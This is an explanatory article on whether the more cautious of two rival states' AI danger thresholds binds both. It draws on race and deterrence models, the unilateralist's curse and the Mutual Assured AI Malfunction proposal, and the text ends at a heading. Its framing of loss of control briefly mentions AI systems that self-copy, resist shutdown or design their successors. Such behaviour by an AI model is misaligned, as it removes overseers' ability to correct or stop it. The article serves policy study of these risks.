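# Whether the more cautious rival's AI danger threshold becomes the binding line

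## Danger thresholds, preventive action and the question of whose line counts

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that humans could lose control of an AI system beyond a certain level of capability, and some strategists fear that the first country to reach such a level could dominate all the others. Governments may disagree about where that level is, and a government that sets its threshold lower than a rival's may halt its own work and threaten to halt the rival's too. People who write about AI and national security disagree about whether such a threat would hold both countries to the lower threshold or only make the less worried one hurry.

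A state's danger threshold is the level of AI capability at which it judges that going further risks more than it gains. Of two rivals, the cautious state is the one with the lower threshold, and the bolder state is the other. These labels describe only that judgement, so a cautious state may be aggressive in every other respect, and it is the one that might threaten force.

### Why two states can hold different thresholds

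Many danger thresholds are based on the fear of loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Published definitions of the term differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, applies it only to scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the looser definition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, under which humans need only lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control and no AI system works against them. A government that adopted the European wording would probably find AI too dangerous at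 a lower level of capability than one that worried only about irreversible losses.

Suppose, ignoring the rival for now, that standing still is worth 0 to a state, a successful project is worth 1, and loss of control is worth −C. If the chance of loss of control is p, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p) − pC, which falls to zero when p = 1/(1 + C). A state that thinks loss of control is nine times as bad as success is good should stop once p reaches 10%, and one that thinks it is 99 times as bad should stop at 1%. If p rises with capability, the danger threshold is the capability level at which the state's own estimate of p reaches this break-even value.

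Experts do not agree on a value for p. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% as the risk of catastrophe from racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In the surveys behind that number, which covered more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% gave outcomes that grave at least a 10% chance, and the rest put the chance lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement to different views about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Two governments with identical intelligence reports could disagree in good faith on all three questions.

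States can also differ about the stakes. A state that expects the winner of an AI race to take everything will accept more risk than the arithmetic above allows, because it also expects a bad outcome if it stands still. Roussel and colleagues model this with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1, alongside the gap in capability between the two states and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Their "catastrophic threshold" is the point at which the possible cost of uncontrolled AI outweighs the expected payoff of the race. It is a level of cost, whereas a danger threshold is a level of capability, but the underlying judgement is much the same. They also distinguish the cost at which a state would pause if its rival paused too from the cost at which it would pause while the rival raced on. So where a government draws its line may depend on whether its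 rival is still racing.

States may also differ in their tolerance of risk. Two states that agree about p and C might still reach different decisions, because one will take any gamble with a positive expected value and the other wants a wide margin before it stakes its survival on an estimate.

Describing AI capability as a "level" is a simplification, because AI systems improve at different tasks at different speeds. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over stopping a rival's superintelligence project by force, notes that there is no definitive point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to another country to justify an attack. A state may therefore tie its threshold to particular AI abilities, such as self-copying or resisting shutdown, or to an activity. The activity mentioned most often is intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous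 AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

### A danger that the builder shares

A state that builds a better missile expects to keep command of it, which makes it a threat to the rival. Losing control of AI is a failure of the developer's own project, and Roussel and colleagues treat the resulting harm as a "public cost" because it falls on developer and rival alike. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the same assumption in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. In standard models of research races, a failed investor loses what it invested, whereas in Tan's model winner and loser both bear the catastrophe.

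This changes what the rivals can usefully say to each other, because a promise of peaceful use might calm a neighbour who fears a missile but not one who believes the promise and doubts the builder's competence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that even the builder's allies would have grounds for grave concern, since they too would suffer from a loss of control. The builder also has its own reason to stop somewhere, so they disagree partly about facts, such as how likely an accident is and at what level of capability.

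*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes two motives for threatening a rival's AI projects: fear that the rival will gain a strategic advantage, and fear that it will build misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with its makers' intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja appeal to both. They argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that an intelligence recursion could end either with one country dominant or with nobody in control. Either fear leads a state to demand that its rival stop. So does a policy of containment, which aims to hold down the rival's power, whatever safety reasons policymakers give for it. The state receiving the demand cannot tell from the demand alone which of these three motives is behind it.

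### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known scheme for such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). The paper describes a deterrence regime, resembling nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which rivals meet any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. One rival's judgement that a project has become intolerable would be enough to trigger a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an escalation ladder that runs from small, covert and focused measures to large, open and broadly damaging ones, and finally to hostilities that reach beyond AI. The lower rungs give the target a chance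 to back down. Delaney separates two claims that readers of the proposal tend to conflate. The descriptive claim is that such threats and attacks will keep a country from developing superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for rivals to advance slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about.

### What kind of threat it is

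Much of the vocabulary for threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains Schelling's terms for military readers. Deterrence is a threat that keeps an adversary from starting something. Compellence is a threat that makes an adversary do something, or stop what it has already begun. Compellence is harder because the target has to give way in public, whereas a deterred state can always say that it never meant to act. A demand without a deadline also gives the target no reason to move. Biddle cites Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35% of the time.

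A cautious state's threat could be deterrence or compellence, depending on when it comes. "Do not begin an intelligence recursion" is deterrence if the bolder state has not begun one. Once the work is under way, the same limit requires the bolder state to shut down a running programme, so the threat becomes compellence. A demand to admit inspectors is compellence from the start. A cautious state that waits for better evidence of danger may therefore have to compel the bolder state rather than deter it, which is harder.

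Deterrent and compellent threats both need assurance, which is a promise, stated or implied, that a state that complies will not face punishment or further pressure. As Biddle explains, a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. In deterrence the promise is fairly easy to believe because no attack is yet taking place, but compellence makes it harder to believe because the target has to wonder how much the other side will demand next.

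A state can deter a rival by denial, which means convincing it that its project will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the harm will outweigh the gains even if the project succeeds. MIRI classifies sabotage of the AI project itself as denial, and the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, where attacks spread to things unconnected with AI, as partly punishment. If the cautious state could reliably make every forbidden project fail, the bolder state's opinion of the danger would hardly matter. Under a threat of punishment, the bolder state still chooses, and it may decide that the gains justify accepting the punishment. Schelling used the term "brute force" for action that requires no decision from the opponent. A state that destroys a rival's project outright has moved from coercion to brute force, at least until the rival rebuilds.

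Preventive action means sabotage or attack intended to stop a danger that the attacker expects later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes it from pre-emption by motive. A pre-emptive attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker usually expects the military balance to shift against it and wants to fight sooner rather than later. The study treats Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the archetype of pre-emption and Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq as the classic case of prevention. There is no sharp boundary between the two categories, but international law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence and usually does not accept preventive ones.

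Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption". By RAND's definitions most of it is prevention, because the sabotage would come while the rival was still building, before any attack was on its way. Their partial answer is that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, so disrupting the project counts as self-defence. That argument rests on the fear of domination and fits loss of control less well, since the harm there would come from an accident rather than a decision to attack.

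### Which threshold becomes the binding line

On an illustrative scale of AI capability from 0 to 100, suppose the cautious state's danger threshold is 40 and the bolder state's is 80. The cautious state objects to anything above 40, but because attacking a powerful rival is also dangerous, it might not act until the rival reached 60. That level is its action threshold. A red line, which MIRI defines as a clearly communicated trigger for a response, can differ from the action threshold, since a government could announce one at 40 while privately intending to do nothing before 60. The binding line is the level of capability that neither state in fact exceeds.

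The binding line could fall at the lower threshold, if the threat makes the bolder state stop where its rival wants. It could fall at the higher one, if the bolder state ignores or defeats the threat and stops only because of its own fears. It could also fall somewhere between, perhaps near 60, where the threat starts to have an effect, or at a level the two states negotiate. Neither threshold is guaranteed to hold. Roussel and colleagues model one outcome in which both states keep racing, even though both accept that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's lead more.

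If development halted at 40, that alone would not show that the threat had worked. Biddle makes the general point that nobody can be sure why a state refrained from something. A bolder state might stop at 40 because it ran out of money or because new evidence had lowered its own danger threshold. The definitions also don't specify which country plays which role. Delaney casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity, and adds that the roles could be reversed.

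One view is that if the cautious state can credibly threaten preventive action, its lower danger threshold limits both states, whatever the bolder one thinks of the risk. The other is that the bolder state will see the threat as a pretext for containment and race harder, which raises the binding threshold or removes it. Much depends on what each government believes about the other's beliefs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if decision-makers already believe in it, and that their belief may depend mostly on whether they think their adversaries regard AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or as a route to decisive advantage. The first view requires the bolder state to believe that its rival is frightened enough to act. In the second, the bolder state believes that its rival will act but doesn't believe that safety is the reason.

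## Without a threat, the bolder state's threshold decides

On the earlier scale, the cautious state's danger threshold is 40 and the bolder state's is 80. If neither makes a threat, the cautious state stops at 40, while the bolder state has no reason of its own to stop there and continues to 80. The cautious state considers the range between 40 and 80 too dangerous, and a loss of control anywhere in it would harm both countries. The cautious state therefore gives up the benefits of going further but still bears much of the risk. A threat of preventive action is worth making only if it would improve on this outcome.

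### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general version of the problem. In one example, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one calculates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, lowering the temperature by almost a degree for everyone.

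Their model has N actors considering the same act, whose true value V* nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single actor will wrongly approve a harmful act with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The act happens unless all N refuse, so its probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a harmful act with V* = −1, and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, that probability is 16% with one actor, 29% with two and about 50% with four. The risk grows even though no actor is more reckless, because the actor with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when the average is accurate.

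The same thing happens with danger thresholds. If the actual safe limit is 60, and each state's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20, the higher of the two estimates will average about 71. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. The larger the measurement errors, the further the higher estimate will tend to exceed the safe limit.

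Bostrom and colleagues think a sufficiently rational actor could correct for this by asking how far to trust its estimate if everyone else has declined. In one version of their model, two actors who reason this way should each go ahead only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, rather than zero. A bolder state that did the same would treat its rival's lower threshold as evidence against its own and stop short of 80, but it would first have to believe that the rival's threshold was an honest estimate. The paper's other remedies include deferring to existing law and holding a majority vote. National laws don't help between countries, because the nation with the most favourable view of the act is the most likely to permit it. A vote between two states that disagree would end in a tie.

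Despite the curse, the bolder state may be right on a particular occasion. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. If the safe limit were 85, the bolder state's persistence would benefit everyone.

### Adding the wish to win

The actors in that model all want what is best for everyone, whereas states also want to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later work on AI races starts from. In it, each team has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth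 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead exceeds the enmity. Any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster at maximum enmity, and 40% at half that enmity. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows both.

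The teams in this model agree on how bad a disaster would be and how much safety reduces the chance of one. They race anyway, so two states could both pass their own danger thresholds without disagreeing. Without a threat, the race stops at the bolder state's threshold if that state feels free to stop.

### When only one state thinks the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when two rivals could hold back. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach artificial general intelligence receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

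Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable because neither country gains by changing course alone.

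Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, which they list as a limitation of the model. Their payoff table also shows what happens when perceptions differ. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the gain from accelerating against a slow rival is 2. The bolder state thinks that c is 1, so it accelerates whatever its rival does. The cautious state thinks that c is 5 and would hold back if the other did. But because the bolder state accelerates, the cautious state bears c either way. Its expected payoff is −1 if it holds back and 1 if it accelerates, so it accelerates too. If both had put c at 5, each could have stayed at the baseline pace with a payoff of 6. The bolder state's estimate therefore decides the outcome for both, because the cautious state would accelerate however high it put c, even at 500.

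Tan finds the same effect in a race that is already under way. A state deploys first once the value of the AI reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of the investment, S is the share of the prize left for whoever comes second, and π is the probability that the AI is safe. The harm from a catastrophe does not appear in the formula because a state suffers it whether it leads or follows.

Fear of catastrophe can even push a state to go first. If a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, Tan adds an incentive to go first equal to D(π_self − π_rival), where D is the harm from a catastrophe and π is the probability that a project is safe. If the harm is ten times as large as the benefit of the prize, and the state thinks its own project is ten percentage points more likely to be safe, that incentive is as large as the prize itself. A frightened government may therefore race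 if it mainly fears a careless rival, and will stop only if it also fears the technology in its own hands.

These results depend on the assumption that restraint by one side does not reduce the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies would change if two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one.

### What a pause buys in the model of Roussel and colleagues

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's safety level determines the risk, which gives restraint some value. The two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, can each race or pause. A pause is a temporary halt to make the work safe, and a state that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence. Racing carries the 15% chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier, so its safety level s is 0.85, while pausing has a safety level of 1.

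The frontrunner's lead, or capability gap, is Δ, and σ stands for technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A large σ pushes this towards even odds. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which has the same effect as 0.15 of extra capability. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. The expected utility of state i against state j is then

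EU = P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

Setting the value of pausing equal to the value of racing gives two thresholds for each state. Its cooperation threshold is the cost of catastrophe above which it pauses if its rival also pauses:

C = [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

Its unilateral break threshold is the cost above which it pauses even though its rival races:

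C = [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, so the further behind a state is, the more it must fear catastrophe before it will pause. The table gives the values for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). A figure of 2 means catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Frontrunner's lead | Frontrunner pauses if laggard pauses | Laggard pauses if frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner pauses alone | Laggard pauses alone |
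|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | at any cost above 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds". At parity, if C is below 1.6, the states are in Preemption, where the only stable outcome is that both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable and each state's choice depends on what it expects from the other. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever it expects from the other.

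In the fourth world, Subversion, the frontrunner is worried enough to pause alone, but the laggard isn't worried enough to pause even if the frontrunner does. With these settings, this can happen only if the lead is more than about 0.13, slightly less than the boost from racing. At a lead of 0.2, it happens whenever C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

The frontrunner's choice to pause in Subversion is reasonable. If both states race with a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If the frontrunner pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but catastrophe now requires the laggard to win and then fail, which has a probability of about 6%. The frontrunner's pause also gives the laggard a reason to race, since racing wins 38% of the time and pausing too would win only 12%.

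A lone pause therefore provides some protection, depending on who is ahead. Between equals, it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the state that keeps racing will probably win. If the cautious state is 0.2 behind, its pause hardly changes the risk.

All this assumes that C is objective and the same for both states. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but each threshold applies to one state at a time, so it is easy to try different values. Suppose that the states are level, and the cautious one puts C at 10 and the bolder one at 1. The cautious state then pauses whatever the other does, while the bolder state races whatever the other does. This outcome is Subversion, which cannot occur between equals in the original model. If the cautious state puts C at 5 instead, it would join a mutual pause but won't pause alone, so both states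 race because the bolder one still races regardless.

The exception is when the bolder state is well ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and the same estimates of 1 and 10, it expects to win anyway, so it will pause if the laggard does, and the two states are in the world of Trust. But it has agreed only to finish later and more safely, and nothing in the model makes it accept a lower final level of capability.

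The cautious state could also try to lower the thresholds peacefully. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, perhaps through a believable promise to share the benefits, lowers the two thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, new government safety institutes and opinion polls. Several of the polls surveyed only Americans. If concern grows in just one of the two countries, their thresholds move further apart.

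### Whether trust would be enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about restraint in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage would give rivals reason to attack the project before it was finished. The advantage would probably also require a very sudden jump in capability, which is when loss of control is most likely. Even a successful project could leave a handful of people with enough power to end democracy at home.

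Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and will race only if it expects the other to race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be at least one in two. They infer that inspection and monitoring could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect, and that there would be little need to enforce it by military means.

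They also show how restraint fails when trust is missing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate, outcomes Washington considers equally bad. A government that puts national survival first will go ahead, although it believes the project could end humanity.

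The trust dilemma requires both states to prefer mutual restraint, and whether they do depends on the level of capability. Above 80, both would like to stop, and good monitoring could give each the confidence to do so. Between 40 and 80, the bolder state thinks continuing is worth the risk, and it would continue even if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped. Better trust can therefore lower the binding line to 80, but to lower it further the cautious state has to change the bolder state's mind or its incentives.

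None of these models lets one state stop the other by force. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose how careful to be, and Roussel and colleagues' states can only race or pause. In a repeated version of the RAND model, the only punishment for breaking an understanding is that the rival accelerates permanently. Katzke and Futerman describe attacks on AI projects as a danger of racing, but the states in their payoff table can only cooperate or defect. Bostrom and colleagues do consider cases in which any single actor can block an act, such as a veto in the United Nations Security Council, and there the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. A cautious state that could reliably stop its rival's project would hold such a veto. With a safe limit of 60 and the errors assumed earlier, the binding threshold would then be the lower of the two, which averages about 49, instead of the higher,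 which averages about 71.

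## The case that the more cautious state's threshold governs both

No treaty gives the cautious state a veto over its rival's AI research, so it would have to create one by threatening to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states already have this power, and that a state can expect rivals to disable its AI project if any one of them finds the risk unacceptable.

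Any frightened state with the means can act without the agreement of other rivals and without convincing the builder that it is right. The lowest threshold therefore counts, however calm the other states are. The frightened state doesn't even have to be good at AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

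### The argument in four premises

The argument assumes that the cautious state can see that its rival is about to cross the line, can stop the project, and would rather attack than accept the risk. It also assumes that the bolder state knows all this and would rather halt than be attacked. If these assumptions hold, the bolder state stops at the cautious state's line and no attack takes place.

The bolder state may stop even if it thinks its rival's estimate of the danger is absurd, because it only has to predict what the rival will do. This is a more familiar problem than predicting whether a future AI system will escape human control, since governments have long had to judge whether other governments mean what they say and have no experience with superintelligence.

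MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. Besides the four premises, they require that the target cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line, that the threatening state can communicate the line clearly, and that the target responds to costs and benefits. MIRI illustrates the framework with Taiwan, where the United States leaves its exact response to a Chinese attack ambiguous but wants Beijing to expect costs greater than the gains.

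In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford criticizes the scheme but also sets out a version of its logic based on fear of domination. If China believes that American superintelligence would mean American domination of the world, it will risk war to prevent it. If the United States would rather concede some AI development than fight China, it will give way. A state that fears domination can also try to build superintelligence first, and Wildeford expects China to race and threaten at the same time. A state that fears loss of control gains less from racing, because its own success would not undo an accident in the rival's laboratory, so it has more reason to rely on the threat.

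The argument requires all four premises above to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. Delaney gives about 70% to the first step of a similar argument, that Beijing will come to see American superintelligence as a decisive strategic threat. If each of the four premises had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%. They are not fully independent, since a state that can watch a project closely will also find it easier to sabotage.

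### Why a threat can prevent arming without a war

A rival that is gaining power simply because its economy is growing faster cannot easily promise to stop, and there is no particular decision for a threat to influence. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come instead from military investment, which governments choose to make. They show that peace prevails if the investment is perfectly visible. The potential investor expects that investing would bring a preventive war, so it does not invest, and the other side has no reason to attack.

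This is the closest that general theory comes to the claim about AI. A state can choose not to start a large training run or an intelligence recursion. The theory also explains how a threat can work without leaving a trace, since the rival's restraint removes the reason for war.

Debs and Monteiro's result, that the threat of attack keeps the peace, depends on states being able to see each other's investments. If a state can invest in secret, it may hope to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may start a war without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

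### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each further level of AI capability is worth 10 to the state that reaches it, and that each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The two states estimate the risk at each level differently, so they expect different net gains from each step.

| Step to | Risk seen by cautious state | Its net gain | Risk seen by bolder state | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
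| Level 2 | 5% | +5 | 1% | +9 |
| Level 3 | 20% | −10 | 5% | +5 |
| Level 4 | 50% | −40 | 20% | −10 |

Without a threat, the cautious state stops at level 2 because it refuses level 3. The bolder state goes on to level 3 and refuses only level 4, so the binding line is level 3.

Now let the cautious state attack a project that is heading for level 3. The attack costs the attacker 15, whether or not it works, and succeeds with probability s. If the cautious state does nothing, it expects to lose 20, which is a 20% chance of losing 100. If it attacks, it pays 15 and still faces the original danger whenever the attack fails, for an expected loss of 15 + 20(1 − s). Attacking is better if

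20s > 15, or s > 0.75.

At s = 0.9, the cautious state expects to lose 17 by attacking and 20 by waiting, so its threat to attack is credible. At s = 0.6, it expects to lose 23 by attacking, which is more than the 20 it expects to lose by waiting. It is as frightened as before, but it won't attack, and a bolder state that knows this will go on to level 3.

The cautious state would be more willing to attack a project heading for level 4, where its expected loss is 50 and s need only exceed 0.3. If s is 0.6, its threat is credible but has no effect, because it applies only to going to level 4, which the bolder state does not want to do anyway.

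The action threshold therefore limits the bolder state, and the cautious state's fear matters only through its effect on that threshold. In this example, the cautious state rejects a step for itself once it thinks the risk exceeds 10%, but it attacks a rival's project only when it thinks the risk exceeds 15%/s, which is about 17% if s is 0.9.

Better evidence of danger would narrow that gap. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it could see the other side's leading AI systems undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. If this evidence raised the cautious state's estimate for level 3 from 20% to 40%, the attack would be worthwhile at any s above 0.375.

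Fear of domination, a second motive, makes the cautious state's threat more credible. If that state also expected to lose 10 in power and influence once its rival reached level 3, it would have 30 at stake instead of 20, and s would have to exceed only 0.5. But this fear gives the bolder state a reason to doubt that the threat is about safety.

If an attack reduced the cautious state's payoff by only 4 and worked 90% of the time, that state would attack any rival project that it thought more than about 4.4% likely to end in catastrophe. That includes projects at level 2, even though it considers that level's 5% risk acceptable for itself. It would do so because it would share the harm from its rival's accident but not the benefit of its rival's success. The bolder state would then face a lower limit than the cautious state sets for itself, and that limit would be hard to distinguish from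 containment.

### When the bolder state gives way

The bolder state expects a net gain g from level 3, which is 5 in the example. If it continues and the cautious state attacks, its project survives with probability 1 − s. The attack also does extra damage D, meaning harm beyond the loss of the step itself. Continuing is worth (1 − s)g − D, and halting is worth 0, so it halts if

D > (1 − s)g.

With s = 0.9, this becomes D > 0.5. The extra damage only has to exceed a tenth of the gain the bolder state hoped for, because that state would probably lose the gain anyway.

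A higher success rate, s, makes the attack more worth launching and reduces what the bolder state can expect to gain from the project. Since the threat is credible only when s exceeds 0.75, the damage needed for deterrence, D, never has to be more than 1.25. By this reasoning, a state that can credibly threaten to stop the project will almost always deter it as well. A threat of pure punishment would be much harder to make, since an attack that did nothing to stop the project would have to do damage worth more than 5.

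All this assumes that the bolder state is certain of an attack. If it thinks the chance is only a, it halts if

D > (1 − as)g / a.

With s still at 0.9, a bolder state that thinks an attack is 80% likely halts if D exceeds 1.75. If it thinks an attack is 50% likely, it halts only if D exceeds 5.5, which is eleven times the threshold when attack is certain. Doubt about the cautious state's willingness to attack raises the threshold so much because the bolder state keeps the whole gain if the attack never comes.

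This affects how precise a red line has to be. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity, citing American generals who have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No rival has tried to find out where that line is. But nuclear retaliation would do so much damage (D in the example) that even a small chance of it deters. Sabotaging a data centre does much less damage, so the threat has to be clearer. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose continuing talks to clarify the lines, with early and limited sabotage as a last resort.

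The cautious state may also be unsure whether its rival has begun work on level 3. If it puts the chance at q, it attacks when 20qs > 15. With s = 0.9, it attacks once q exceeds about 0.83, accepting a risk of up to one in six that the rival has not begun. If the loss from attacking were only 5, it would attack once q exceeded about 0.28. Attacking on a mistaken suspicion is the danger in Debs and Monteiro's case of hidden investment, and better weapons increase it.

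A bolder state that expects to suffer such mistakes gains less from obeying. If it expects the same extra damage with probability r even after halting, it will halt only if D(1 − r) > (1 − s)g. At r = 0.5, the damage needed to make it halt doubles from 0.5 to 1, and at r = 1 no amount is enough. The threat therefore depends on assurance, because it works only to the extent that obeying makes an attack less likely.

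### Whether an attack costs more than a halt

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr dispute the assumption that an attack would do much extra damage. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI development suffers essentially the same harm as one whose rival attacks it, "loss of the program". In the example, D is then zero. The bolder state gets nothing from halting, while continuing gives it a 10% chance of keeping a gain of 5 and can't leave it worse off. It will therefore continue unless an attack is certain to succeed.

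Hendrycks and Khoja don't accept that a state would behave like this in practice, but argue the scheme would be useful even against one that did.

One is the escalation ladder, whose early steps would show that the cautious state was serious and so raise a, the bolder state's estimate of the chance of attack. If the bolder state pressed on and refused all talks, it would give other states what Hendrycks and Khoja consider ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions, and those states could then justify harsher measures. The prospect of such measures raises D, which answers the objection more directly.

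They also point out that a state that expects sabotage has to guard its laboratories and data centres even if nobody attacks, which leaves less for research. Whether this deters the state depends on how many resources protection takes. Suppose that protection cuts s from 0.9 to 0.7. The cautious state no longer attacks, so the bolder state gains 5 minus whatever it spent on protection. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the bolder state only if protection would take more than 5.

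The most effective part of the reply is Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal to attach the threat to especially dangerous methods of development, such as an intelligence recursion, to push the rival towards safer ones. Suppose that the bolder state can also reach level 3 by a slower method worth 4 to it instead of 5, and that the cautious state puts the risk of this method at 10%. The cautious state won't attack, because its expected loss of 10 is less than it would lose by attacking. The bolder state can then gain 4 without being attacked, or try the recursion for a 10% chance of 5. It gives up the recursion even if D is zero, so the objection fails.

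However, the bolder state still reaches level 3. The threat has changed only how it gets there. This is better evidence that MAIM is useful than that the lower threshold limits both states.

The objection also seems to exaggerate how much a state would lose by halting. A state that stops at level 2 gives up the next step but keeps its existing AI systems and data centres. An attack that destroyed the data centres could also take away much of the value of level 2, which is 10 in the example, and D would then be far above 0.5. A state that never begins a project also avoids spending money that an attack would waste. The objection is therefore stronger once the money is spent, which is another reason why deterrence is easier than compellence.

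The cautious state's threat is weakest as a deterrent when it relies on discreet sabotage. An operation that ruins only one training run might do almost no further damage, and the bolder state could try again. Discreet operations are probably also the least risky for the cautious state, which makes the threat to use them the easiest to believe. The cautious state may therefore have to choose between a threat that is easy to believe and one that is damaging enough to deter its rival. An escalation ladder is meant to provide both, but it works only if the bolder state believes that its rival would carry out the more damaging steps.

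### Small steps and fast finishes

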